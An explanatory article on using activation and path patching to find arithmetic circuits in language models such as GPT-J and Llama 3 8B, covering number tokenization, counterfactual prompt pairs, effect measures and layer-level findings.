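# Path patching for finding arithmetic circuits in language models, and why numbers of several tokens are hard for it

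## Background: how a language model receives numbers, and what a circuit is

Path patching is a method for finding which parts of a language model carry out a task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained models do by studying their internal computation. A researcher runs the model on a reference prompt and on an altered version of it, called the counterfactual prompt. The researcher then copies some of the internal activity from the counterfactual run into the reference run, lets it affect the rest of the model only along chosen routes, and measures how much the answer changes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

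Arithmetic soon became another test case, because a sum has one right answer and a short program can write thousands of prompts of the same form. How a model gets the answer is also an open question. It might follow a general procedure such as column addition, recall sums from its training text, or do something in between. Path patching is simplest to apply when each number is a single token. Many models split numbers into several tokens, which makes the circuit much harder to find.

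### From the prompt to a probability

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 - 68 =" as its running example for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. The correct continuation is 158.

A tokenizer, which the developers fix before training, first cuts the text into tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary item has an integer ID, which picks out one vector from a table of embeddings (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). The model operates on these vectors, not on the characters. Nikankin and colleagues count four tokens in the prompt: "226", the minus sign, "68" and "=". The ID of "226" doesn't indicate that 226 is larger than 68 or that it ends in a 6, so the model has to learn such facts in training.

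Llama 3 and GPT-2 are decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. Such a model holds one vector for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Researchers call the vector at a position, as it moves through the layers, the residual stream. Each component adds its output to the stream. If x is the stream that enters an attention layer and y is the layer's output, the stream that leaves is x + y. The final vector at any position is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the components at that position. Patching depends on this because a researcher can replace one term of the sum without changing the others.

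Two kinds of component update the stream. Attention heads, the first kind, move information between positions. A head at the "=" position, for example, computes a weight for every position it can attend to, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Its query and key matrices determine the weights, and its value and output matrices determine what it writes into the stream.

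MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately. At "=", an MLP layer takes in the stream, computes one number, the activation, for each of several thousand neurons, multiplies each activation by that neuron's own output vector, and adds the total back to the stream. It can therefore combine 226 with 68 only after attention heads have brought information about both numbers to "=".

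After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the last position, which is "=" in this prompt, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score z, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token:

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter. If "158" has a logit one unit above that of "157", the model gives it e times the probability, or about 2.7 times. When an answer needs more than one token, the model appends the first one to the prompt and runs again.

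Attention in these models is causally masked, so position i can take in information from position j only if j ≤ i. The stream at "226" therefore contains no information about the minus sign or 68. At "68" both operands and the operator are available, so the subtraction could begin there, one position before the model must output the answer, though it may begin later. Nikankin and colleagues trained classifiers to read the answer from each position and layer of Llama 3 8B, and got high accuracy only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards.

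The mask also lets researchers check their search code. If two prompts differ only in the second operand, the activations at the first operand and the operator are identical in both runs, so swapping them must change nothing.

### How tokenizers split numbers

Most tokenizers first split the text by fixed rules, a step called pretokenization, and then learn their vocabulary by merging symbols that often occur together. The rules limit which strings can become tokens. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, calls pretokenization a design choice with large influence. For numbers, it usually determines which strings of digits become tokens.

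Tokenizers differ mainly in how many digits they put in one token. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) studies the sum 347 + 231 in Llama 3, where each number is one token, and repeats the experiments on Google's Gemma 2, where each digit is one token. Tokenizers that group digits also differ in the direction in which they form the groups, as the table shows with 1347 in place of 347. Dots in the table mark the boundaries between tokens, and spaces are omitted.

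| Rule for digits | Models | 347 + 231 = | 1347 + 231 = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three from the left | Llama 3, GPT-4o | 347 · + · 231 · = | 134 · 7 · + · 231 · = |
| Groups of three from the right | Arcee Trinity Large | 347 · + · 231 · = | 1 · 347 · + · 231 · = |
| One token per digit | Llama 2, Gemma 2 | 3 · 4 · 7 · + · 2 · 3 · 1 · = | 1 · 3 · 4 · 7 · + · 2 · 3 · 1 · = |

In Llama 3, a single-token number has at most three digits. Nikankin and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1,000 inclusive, which is one number too many. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer assigns single tokens to the integers from 0 to 999. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, likewise found that the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so that 1000 becomes "100" and "0". The classifiers of Nikankin and colleagues distinguish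 1,000 possible answers, which fits the range 0 to 999. The error hardly affects their results, but prompts for this model can only use numbers up to 999 if each number must be a single token.

GPT-J, a model from 2021, uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which has no rule for grouping digits. A number gets its own token if its digits occurred together often enough in the tokenizer's training text, so two numbers of equal length can take different numbers of tokens. Fu and colleagues count 819 single-token numbers for GPT-2 and 1,000 for Llama 3. Early work on circuits in GPT-J used only numbers from 1 to 300.

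Newer models split numbers in different ways. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 splits them mostly into single digits, and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 mainly into groups of three. OpenAI's recent open-weight models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), and Fu and colleagues count 1,000 single-token numbers for DeepSeek-V3. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567.

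The evidence on how Anthropic's Claude splits numbers is indirect. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, sent increasingly long prefixes of forty-digit numbers to Anthropic's token-counting service for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The count rose at the first digit and at every third digit after it, up to the fortieth. Grouping digits in threes from the left would produce this pattern, but the service returns estimated counts and does not show the token boundaries. How Claude splits numbers has little practical bearing on patching outside Anthropic, because the method needs access to a model's activations, which for most researchers means using a model with open weights.

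The direction of grouping matters because of the causal mask. When digits are grouped from the left, the token "134" stands for 1,340 in 1347 but 134,000 in 134756. Its place value depends on how many digits follow, and the mask makes those digits unavailable at the token's own position. The same problem affects the first digit in a digit-tokenized model, where each digit is its own token. As a partial remedy, *Tokenization counts* (2024) used commas to force grouping from the right in models that otherwise group from the left.

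Models in the same family can split numbers differently. Llama 2 splits them into single digits, while Llama 3 uses groups of three. Microsoft's Phi has probably made the same change, since *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists Phi among the models that split every digit, while *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that Phi-4 keeps every number up to 999 as one token. The pretokenization rules don't fully determine how a tokenizer splits numbers either. Meister trained five tokenizers with the UnigramLM algorithm, and none of them learned a number token longer than one digit, even where the rules allowed three.

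Spaces can also cause mistakes. Desyatirikov notes that Qwen2.5 turns a space before a number into a separate token. This shifts every later position by one. The prompt "226 - 68 =" is four tokens long only if no space becomes its own token. Printing the tokens of every prompt before patching is safest.

### What a circuit is

Wang and colleagues treat a model as a graph. The nodes are the terms of its computation, such as attention heads, neurons and embeddings, and the edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. For the sentence about Mary and John, they proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. They paired each head with the token position where it acts, and the circuit makes up 1.1% of all such pairs in GPT-2 small. A head can therefore belong to a circuit at one position but not at another.

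The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues propose consists of a few attention heads and MLP layers. The heads carry information about the operands and the operator to the last position, where the later MLP layers raise the logit of the answer. Nikankin and colleagues define a circuit as a *minimal* subset of components. Wang and colleagues instead test for minimality after proposing a circuit, and they acknowledge that their own circuit fails the hardest of their tests. Their usage is more convenient because a researcher can propose a circuit first and check afterwards whether it contains too much.

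A component belongs in the subgraph only if the answer depends on it, which attention weights cannot establish. They show which positions a head reads from, but not what the head writes into the stream or whether any later component uses that output. For example, GPT-2 small contains heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads. Two other heads lower the logits of the names they attend to, but look much like name mover heads on a map of attention weights.

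Probes have a related weakness. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a model's activations, like the classifiers that Nikankin and colleagues used to look for the answer. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in a form it can extract, but the model may never use that information. Baeumel and colleagues make this point about earlier work, which had recovered the digits of numbers from the residual stream without testing whether the model calculates with them. They intervened on the activations instead. In their worked example, they ran 347 + 231 and replaced the activations of one group of neurons with those from 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, so its units digit now matched that of the other sum, 773.

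Visible regularities in the activations are even weaker evidence. In many models, the embeddings of numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, but these patterns don't by themselves show that the model has learned something like a last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The pattern with period 10 was stronger in the LSTM, yet a linear probe identified last digits from the LSTM's embeddings no better than chance. For the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The same periods also appear in how often each number occurs in the training text.

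All of this evidence is correlational. To get causal evidence, a researcher must intervene by changing a component's output and observing whether the model's answer changes. Activation patching replaces a component's whole output, while path patching replaces it only along chosen routes. Once an intervention has shown that a component matters, attention maps and probes can still suggest what it does.

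Interventions can mislead too. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, other heads that do not normally copy the name began copying it, so the drop in performance understated how much the original heads had contributed. A researcher who wants to explain how a model completes "226 - 68 =" therefore has to find a candidate circuit, by choosing suitable prompts, intervening on components and tracing the routes through which they affect the answer, and then test it by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains.

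## Choosing the prompt pairs and the measure

Copying an activation from one run into another can change the answer only if the activation differs between the two runs. Patching therefore finds only components that respond to the difference between the reference prompt and the counterfactual prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. If the counterfactual is instead the same sentence in Italian, patching locates the parts that track the language and may miss those that recall the city.

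The choice of counterfactual can hide a circuit's most important components. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tried two kinds of counterfactual on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected at most one of the three name mover heads. When they kept the second "John" and replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, most of their measures detected all three. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the counterfactual of every prompt in advance because two methods tested on different counterfactuals are in effect working on different tasks.

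### Five ways to alter a sum

Researchers have used five kinds of pair to study arithmetic.

| What changes | Reference prompt | Counterfactual prompt | Components that can show an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operands | 25 + 7 = | 40 + 12 = | Those that carry the operands or write the result |
| The operands, but not the result | 25 + 7 = | 14 + 18 = | Those that carry an operand |
| The operator | 11 + 7 = | 11 × 7 = | Those that carry the operator or write the result |
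| Whether there is a calculation | 42 plus 34 is equal to | 42 nothing 34 is equal to | Those that respond to the presence of a calculation |
| Everything except the format | 226 - 68 = | 21 + 17 = | Those that carry an operand or the operator, or write the result |

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used the first three kinds, mainly on GPT-J. For changed operands, they wrote six phrasings per operator and drew 50 pairs of prompts for each. A large effect on such pairs doesn't show whether a component is passing on an operand or writing the result.

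Prompt pairs with the same result help to separate components that carry an operand from components that write the result. Both 25 + 7 and 14 + 18 make 32. If a component carries only the first operand, patching it replaces 25 with 14 but leaves the 7, so 32 should become less likely. A component that writes the result writes 32 in both runs, so patching it should change little. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that a component writes the result if its effect is large when the result changes and small when it doesn't. But a component that carries both operands would show the same pattern, because patching it would replace 25 and 7 with 14 and 18, which still make 32.

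To study the operator, Stolfo and colleagues kept the operands and changed the operation, for example by asking for the product of 11 and 7 instead of their sum. Because of the causal mask, the wording determines which activations can differ between the two runs. In "11 + 7 =", the operator comes after the first operand, so the activations at "11" are the same in both runs. In "the sum of 11 and 7", it comes before both operands, so the activations at either can differ. A script that generates such pairs should exclude cases like 2 + 2 and 2 × 2, which have the same answer.

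In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) used counterfactuals that contain no calculation. They generated 10,000 addition prompts for Llama 2 from 36 templates, then replaced the words that express the calculation while keeping the grammar, as in "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Of the five kinds of counterfactual, only this one can reveal components that detect whether a prompt contains a calculation. It would miss a head that copies 42 to the last position whether or not there is anything to calculate.

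"42 nothing 34" is also an odd phrase that will rarely have appeared in a model's training data. Zhang and Nanda describe a more extreme version of this problem in some earlier work, which made counterfactuals by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. They compared this method with swapping in similar tokens. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping produced peaks up to four times as sharp. When GPT-2 small had to name a later year, the two methods mostly picked out different heads. They recommend swapping tokens because noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data and may disrupt the mechanism under study.

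The example prompts from Nikankin and colleagues, "226 - 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", share only their four-token format. An effect from such a pair shows that a component depends on something in the problem but doesn't identify what, so they had to work out the components' roles by other means. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow changes while exploring and wide ones when confirming a complete circuit. For arithmetic, it also seems reasonable to collect candidate components with unrelated problems and then sort them with narrower pairs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) similarly uses two narrow counterfactuals for multiple-choice questions, one that swaps the correct option's symbol and one that swaps its content.

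### Measuring the effect

Let r and r′ be the correct answers to the reference and counterfactual prompts, respectively. Let z and P be the logits and probabilities in the unpatched reference run, and z\* and P\* their values after patching.

Zhang and colleagues measure the relative change in the correct token's logit:

s = (z\*(r) − z(r)) / z(r)

They call a head a key head if patching it lowers the logit by more than 5%. Patching one of the strongest in Llama 2 7B lowers it by 14%. These percentages are hard to compare across models because logits have no natural zero. Adding 20 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but a fall from 20 to 17.2, which is 14%, would become a fall from 40 to 37.2, which is 7%.

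The logit difference avoids this problem:

LD = z(r) − z(r′)

Dividing the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs puts it on a common scale:

effect = (LD − LD\*) / (LD − LD_cf)

LD_cf is the same difference, z(r) − z(r′), in the counterfactual run. A score of 0 means that patching left the difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means that patching moved it to its counterfactual value. Zhang and Nanda normalise this way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, also recommends dividing by the gap.

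Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it too. It ignores components that raise the logits of all numbers equally. It also suits the way a transformer adds up its components' outputs, since a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit. The effect on the token's probability depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda missed one such head in GPT-2 small when they used probability, because the correct name already had an average probability of only 0.03 in the runs they were patching.

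KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after patching:

D = Σ_t P(t) ln(P(t) / P\*(t))

Divergence can be measured without a second answer, but it also includes changes unrelated to the sum. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses it to study how changing the prompt affects a model's response, and reports that patching two sets of tokens recovered 16.2% of the divergence in one model and 19.3% in another.

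Stolfo and colleagues average the relative changes in the probabilities of both answers:

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Nikankin and colleagues use the same score, and *Failure by Interference* (2025) applies it to bracket matching. If patching raises the probability of the patched-in answer r′ from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowers that of the original answer r from 0.80 to 0.60, the rise contributes 0.09 / 0.01 = 9 and the fall contributes 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 0.33. The score is their average, about 4.7. If r′ instead rises by the same amount from 0.001 to 0.091, and r falls as before, the rise contributes 90 and the score is about 45.

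| Measure | r′ rises from 0.01 to 0.10 | r′ rises from 0.001 to 0.091 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the probability of r′ | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Averaged relative change | 4.7 | 45 |
| Fall in the logit difference, not normalised | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| KL divergence, with all other tokens treated as one | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The averaged score thus depends heavily on how unlikely r′ was before patching, which is a property of the prompt pair, not of the component. Within one pair, the starting probability is the same for every component, so the rises still rank components correctly by how much they raise r′. Averaging over pairs introduces the distortion. One pair that scores 45 and nine that score 0 average 4.5, almost the same as ten pairs that each score 4.7.

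Zhang and Nanda found the same problem when they repeated the GPT-J experiment. The patched-in answer had a tiny probability before patching, so the term that divides its rise by that probability usually dominated the score and exaggerated the differences between layers. They saw an extremely pronounced peak in the MLP layers with the averaged score, as Stolfo and colleagues had.

The location of the peak is better supported than its height. Stolfo and colleagues repeated their measurements with log probabilities, adding the rise in ln P(r′) to the fall in ln P(r). This sum equals the unnormalised fall in the logit difference, and it identified the same parts of the model.

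A patch can score high without transferring the other answer. If it damages the model so that r falls from 0.80 to 0.001 while r′ stays at 0.01, the averaged score is about 400. The logit difference has a milder form of this weakness. If it is 4.4 in the reference run and −4.4 in the counterfactual run, a patch that only makes both answers equally likely scores 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

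*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) warns that normalising can also mislead when a score expresses a hypothesis's error as a share of the damage done by swapping the whole prompt. If the model is usually right and very confident, that swap does so much damage that even a poor hypothesis seems to explain nearly everything.

Some measures don't work with some pairs. "42 nothing 34" has no correct answer, so there is no r′, and the logit difference and the averaged score can't be used unless the researcher picks a wrong answer to compare with. When both sums make 32, r and r′ are the same token and the logit difference is always zero. The averaged score then reduces to (P\* − P)² / (2PP\*), where P and P\* are the probabilities of the shared answer before and after patching. This is positive whether the answer becomes more or less likely,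 so it measures how much patching disturbs the probability, not movement towards another answer.

All these formulas apply only when the answer is one token. Answers of several tokens need either a measure for each token or one for the whole sequence.

### Which prompts to keep

Nikankin and colleagues use only prompts that the model completes correctly, to reduce noise and exclude components that produce wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues also filter their prompts. Zhang and Nanda draw 200 arithmetic prompts and discard those that GPT-J gets wrong. Stolfo and colleagues describe no such filter, and GPT-J's accuracy on their questions was 67.8% overall and 40.8% for division.

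If the model answers a prompt wrongly, the score measures the probability of a number that the model wasn't going to output. It makes sense to check the counterfactual prompt too, because if the model gets it wrong, its activations may carry some number other than r′, and the score would miss a successful transfer.

However, filtering limits what the circuit can explain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour, because a part of a network can act differently on other inputs. A circuit found on filtered prompts explains how the model gets sums right, but may explain little about its errors. For division in GPT-J, the filter would remove more than half the prompts, and the rest are probably easier than average. Reporting accuracy before filtering lets readers judge how much of the task the circuit covers.

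Worked examples in the prompt are another way to raise accuracy. Stolfo and colleagues put two solved problems with the same operation before each question, and Zhang and Nanda did the same. Nikankin and colleagues left out examples so that the circuit would contain only components directly linked to arithmetic. If both prompts in a pair contain the same examples, a component that depends only on the examples has the same activation in both runs, so patching it has no effect. A component that combines the examples with the question can still show an effect, for instance if it uses the examples to determine which operation to perform.

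Examples in the prompt also complicate changes of operator. If the examples are additions and the counterfactual question asks for a product, the examples suggest the wrong operation. Changing the examples too makes the prompts differ in much more than the question's operator. Leaving the examples out avoids both problems, provided the model is accurate enough without them.

### Which run receives the patch

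A researcher can copy counterfactual activations into the reference run to see which ones disrupt the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary for the answer. Denoising, their term for the reverse, copies reference activations into the counterfactual run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer.

The two patching directions can give very different results. Suppose that one head alone carries the first operand to the last position in "226 - 68 =", and that the counterfactual is "21 + 17 =". Patching the head's counterfactual output into the reference run replaces 226 with 21. The model then computes 21 − 68, so 158 becomes less likely and the search finds the head. Patching the head's reference output into the counterfactual run replaces 21 with 226. The model then computes 226 + 17 = 243, so the probability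 of 158 doesn't rise and the search misses the head. Patching in either direction can reveal an MLP layer that writes the result, because in the reference run that layer has already received both operands and the operator.

Redundant components cause the opposite problem. If two heads both carry 68 and either is enough, disrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in a run of "226 - 17 =" could bring back 158. In practice, a backup usually compensates only partly, so disrupting one head has a smaller effect that is usually still visible. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up about 70% of the loss.

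*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) formalizes these cases using three kinds of connection: AND, where all inputs are needed; OR, where any one is enough; and ADDER, where contributions add up. Noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER connections, but only noising recovers complete AND connections and only denoising recovers complete OR connections. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) relies on the same distinction and builds one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Since an arithmetic answer needs both operands and the operator, noising is better for finding the heads that carry them.

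When both prompts are ordinary sums, either can serve as the reference prompt, so a single patched run provides both kinds of evidence. The fall in r shows what the patch disrupted, and the rise in r′ shows whether it brought in the other answer. In the example above, replacing 226 with 21 makes 158 less likely but does not favour 38. If the rise dominates the averaged score, as Zhang and Nanda found for GPT-J's MLP layers, the score favours components that write a complete result over heads that carry a single operand. Reporting the two terms separately avoids this bias.

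## Activation patching: the procedure and what it found for single-token numbers

Activation patching, repeated for every component and token position, produces a map of the layers and positions on which the answer depends.

### The procedure

The steps below take "226 - 68 =" as the reference prompt and "21 + 17 =" as the counterfactual.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output of every attention head and MLP layer at every position.
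2. Run the model on the reference prompt without changing anything, and record the logits or probabilities of 158 and 38.
3. Run the reference prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component and position, for instance head 21 of layer 16 at "=", overwrite its output with the stored one. Let the rest of the model run as usual.
4. Record the values for 158 and 38 again and compute the effect with the chosen measure.
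5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component and position, then repeat everything for the other prompt pairs and average the effects.

Position 3 in one prompt must correspond to position 3 in the other, so both prompts need the same number of tokens in the same arrangement.

Step 3 recomputes the later components rather than freezing them. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run as an ordinary run in which the stored value replaces the computed one at the patching location, after which the computation continues. Every later layer therefore works from an altered residual stream and may produce a different output.

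The patch must also replace the head's original output, not add to it, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) explains. Adding the stored output to the original would leave the head's information about 226 in place. The same study overwrites each head's result just before the output matrix, because in some models several heads share one set of keys and values, and patching those would alter all of these heads together. As a control, the study patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads at the same positions and attributes an effect to its circuit only if it exceeds the effect of patching the random heads.

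### The cost of a full search

Each patched run tests one component at one position. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 1,056 components. Testing all of them at the four positions of "226 - 68 =" takes 4,224 patched runs, plus the two unpatched ones. With 100 prompts for each of four operators, that makes about 1.7 million forward passes. The passes are short, and a researcher can run many in one batch. Testing only the last position would cut the number of patched runs to a quarter. Patching each attention layer as a whole, instead of head by head, would reduce the 4,224 runs to 256.

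Longer prompts take more compute because they add positions to patch. With two solved examples in every prompt, Stolfo and colleagues needed about 15 hours on a single Nvidia A100 to search one type of component in GPT-J over 1,200 prompt pairs, or about 45 seconds per pair.

Gradients offer a cheaper estimate. If a is a component's output in the reference run, a′ its output in the counterfactual run and M the measure, then for small changes

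effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. *Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a refined version that averages the gradient over several steps between the two runs. The estimate can be wrong where the model responds non-linearly, so it makes sense to confirm the highest-scoring components with real patches.

### Separating operands from results in GPT-J

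Stolfo and colleagues wrote that their 2023 study was, to their knowledge, the first to connect mechanistic interpretability with mathematical reasoning in language models. In GPT-J, their main model, they patched whole attention layers and MLP layers, which limited the computation the search needed but did not show which attention heads mattered.

Patching had large effects in only a few places. These were the first MLP layer at the two operands and, at the last position, attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. The effect at the operands is unsurprising because the first MLP layer helps to build the model's representation of each number, so patching it at "25" changes the information about 25 available to all later layers. Changing the operator instead of the operands gave a parallel pattern, with large effects in early MLP layers at the operator and in the same layers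 at the last position.

This map fits a simple account, in which attention carries the operands to the last position and the later MLP layers compute the result there. To test it, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the search with pairs that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, on which a layer that writes the result should have little effect. To compare the two searches, they computed the share of the MLP effect that belongs to the late layers at the last position:

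share = Σ_late ln(1 + E) / Σ_all ln(1 + E)

E is the averaged relative change in the probabilities of the two answers. The numerator sums over the MLP layers in the second half of the model at the last position, and the denominator sums over all MLP layers at all positions. The logarithm keeps a few very large scores from dominating. Neither sum includes attention layers, so the share does not measure how much of the whole calculation happens in the second-half MLP layers at the last position.

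| Model | Results differ | Results are the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA trained further on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

In GPT-J, the late MLP layers lost most of their effect when the two prompts had the same result, as expected if they write the result. The attention layers kept their effect, which is consistent with their carrying a single operand. Among them, layer 13 contributed the most in both searches.

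So no single attention layer seems to carry both operands together, since that would also have cancelled its effect. The late MLP layers might still do so, but Nikankin and colleagues have separate evidence about them. Their probes could read the answer at the last position of GPT-J from layer 17 on, just before the MLP layers with the largest effect, 19 and 20.

Stolfo and colleagues also checked the model's actual output when both sums had the same result. Patching MLP layers 14 to 17 was most likely to make a right answer wrong, while patching layers 19 and 20 was most likely to make a wrong answer right. This would be expected if patching the earlier layers leaves the model with pieces of two different sums, and patching the later layers brings in a finished result.

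The late MLP layers matter less when GPT-J does not have to do arithmetic, even if the answer is a number. Their share was 8.7% when the task was to repeat one of two numbers from the prompt, and 4.2% for factual questions, such as which country has a given capital.

The evidence is weaker for harder sums and for LLaMA. Because LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, Stolfo and colleagues could test it only on sums with one-digit results. On sums with three operands, further training raised Pythia 2.8B's accuracy from 0.9% to 39.7% and the late share from 13.5% to 24.7%. But the late share also rose for pairs with matching results, from 6.7% to 13.6%. After training, the late shares for the two kinds of pair therefore differ by a factor of less than two, compared with about nine for GPT-J on two operands.

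### From layers to heads in Llama 3

Nikankin and colleagues made the search finer by patching each attention head separately. For Llama 3 8B, they used 100 four-token prompts per operator and tested every head and MLP layer at every position. Most MLP layers contributed. The first mattered at the operand and operator positions, and the middle and late layers at the last position. Very few heads had a large effect.

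Three heads served all four operations, and each attended from the last position to one earlier token. (Layer and head numbers start from 0.)

| Head | Token it reads | In "226 - 68 =" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | First operand | 226 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | Operator | − |
| Layer 15, head 13 | Second operand | 68 |

The head that reads the position of "68" might still be copying a partial result of the subtraction. To rule this out, Nikankin and colleagues blocked all attention into the position each head reads from, so that it could hold no information from earlier tokens. The circuit performed as well as before. Each head therefore seems to carry information about only one token, and the model seems to combine 226 and 68 only at the "=" position.

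The number of heads needed depends on the operation. Six heads, together with all the MLP layers, were enough for most of the model's performance on addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20 heads, spread from layer 2 to layer 22. Stolfo and colleagues had found the same layers active for all four operators in GPT-J, but they patched whole attention layers, so they could not have seen a difference in the number of heads.

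Probing and patching give matching results for where the answer appears. In Llama 3 8B, probes could read the answer from layer 16, which is also where the last of the three shared heads acts. From there on, the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues first proposed consists only of MLP layers, so they concluded that these layers write the answer. Their longer lists for single operators include a few later heads, though, mainly for multiplication. They found the same general structure in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 70B.

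### When the last position takes over

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, tested at what depth the last position has all the information needed for the answer, which a map of single components does not show. Yan transplanted the whole residual state from one sum to another. This state contains everything a position has accumulated so far, so the test doesn't depend on finding the right heads.

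Yan used prompts such as "Calculate: 347+231 = " on Llama 3 8B, with three-digit results, and kept only pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly. At a given layer, Yan replaced either the state at the last position or the states at all other positions with those from the other prompt, then let the remaining layers run. The replacement counted as successful only if the model output exactly the other prompt's answer, which is a stricter criterion than a shift in probability.

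| Layer of the transplant | Last position only | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 0% | About 99% |
| 17 to 32 | 100% | About 0% |

Up to layer 16, the earlier positions determine the answer. Patching the last position with its state from another sum has no lasting effect at these layers, because attention in later layers still brings in the original operands. From layer 17 on, the same patch makes the model give the other sum's answer, even though every earlier position still contains the original operands.

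In a second test, Yan zeroed the output of every attention layer from a chosen layer onward. Zeroing layers 17 to 32 reduced accuracy to about 0%, while zeroing layers 18 to 32 left at least 99.9% of the answers correct. The threshold is one layer earlier in Yan's text than in the table of results, and an appendix numbers the final layer 31 instead of 32, so the exact layer is uncertain by one.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, reached a similar boundary without patching in activations from a second prompt. They asked how little communication between positions Llama 3 8B needs for sums such as A + B + C, and restricted the model in three stages:

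- For the first 15 layers (0 to 14), they removed what each position knew about the other operands. They replaced its state with the average over many prompts that had the same token there and the same operators, but different operands elsewhere.
- In layers 15 and 16, they let the last position attend to all the others. Every other position could attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the prompt.
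- From layer 17, they put the last position under the same restriction, so that it had to finish the calculation alone.

The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C prompts that the full model solved. If the model normally added A and B at the position of B and then passed on the subtotal, this restriction should have made it fail. The model can therefore solve these prompts without such a subtotal, though the unrestricted model may still compute one.

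Removing attention from the last position in just one layer of the full model also suggests that layers 15 and 16 are important. Accuracy dropped sharply on every task without it in layer 15, and on all but two without it in layer 16. Mamidanna and colleagues could remove 59 of the 64 heads in these layers and keep 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C. The most important heads include the two operand heads that Nikankin and colleagues found by patching, and these read the same operands in both studies. Another head in layer 15 reads the third operand.

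The shared operator head in layer 2 can be reconciled with the claim that information need not move between positions until layer 15. The averages keep the operators fixed, so the average state at "=" can still contain operator information that this head has moved there. The experiment therefore supports the claim for information about the operands, but doesn't show when information about the operator reaches "=".

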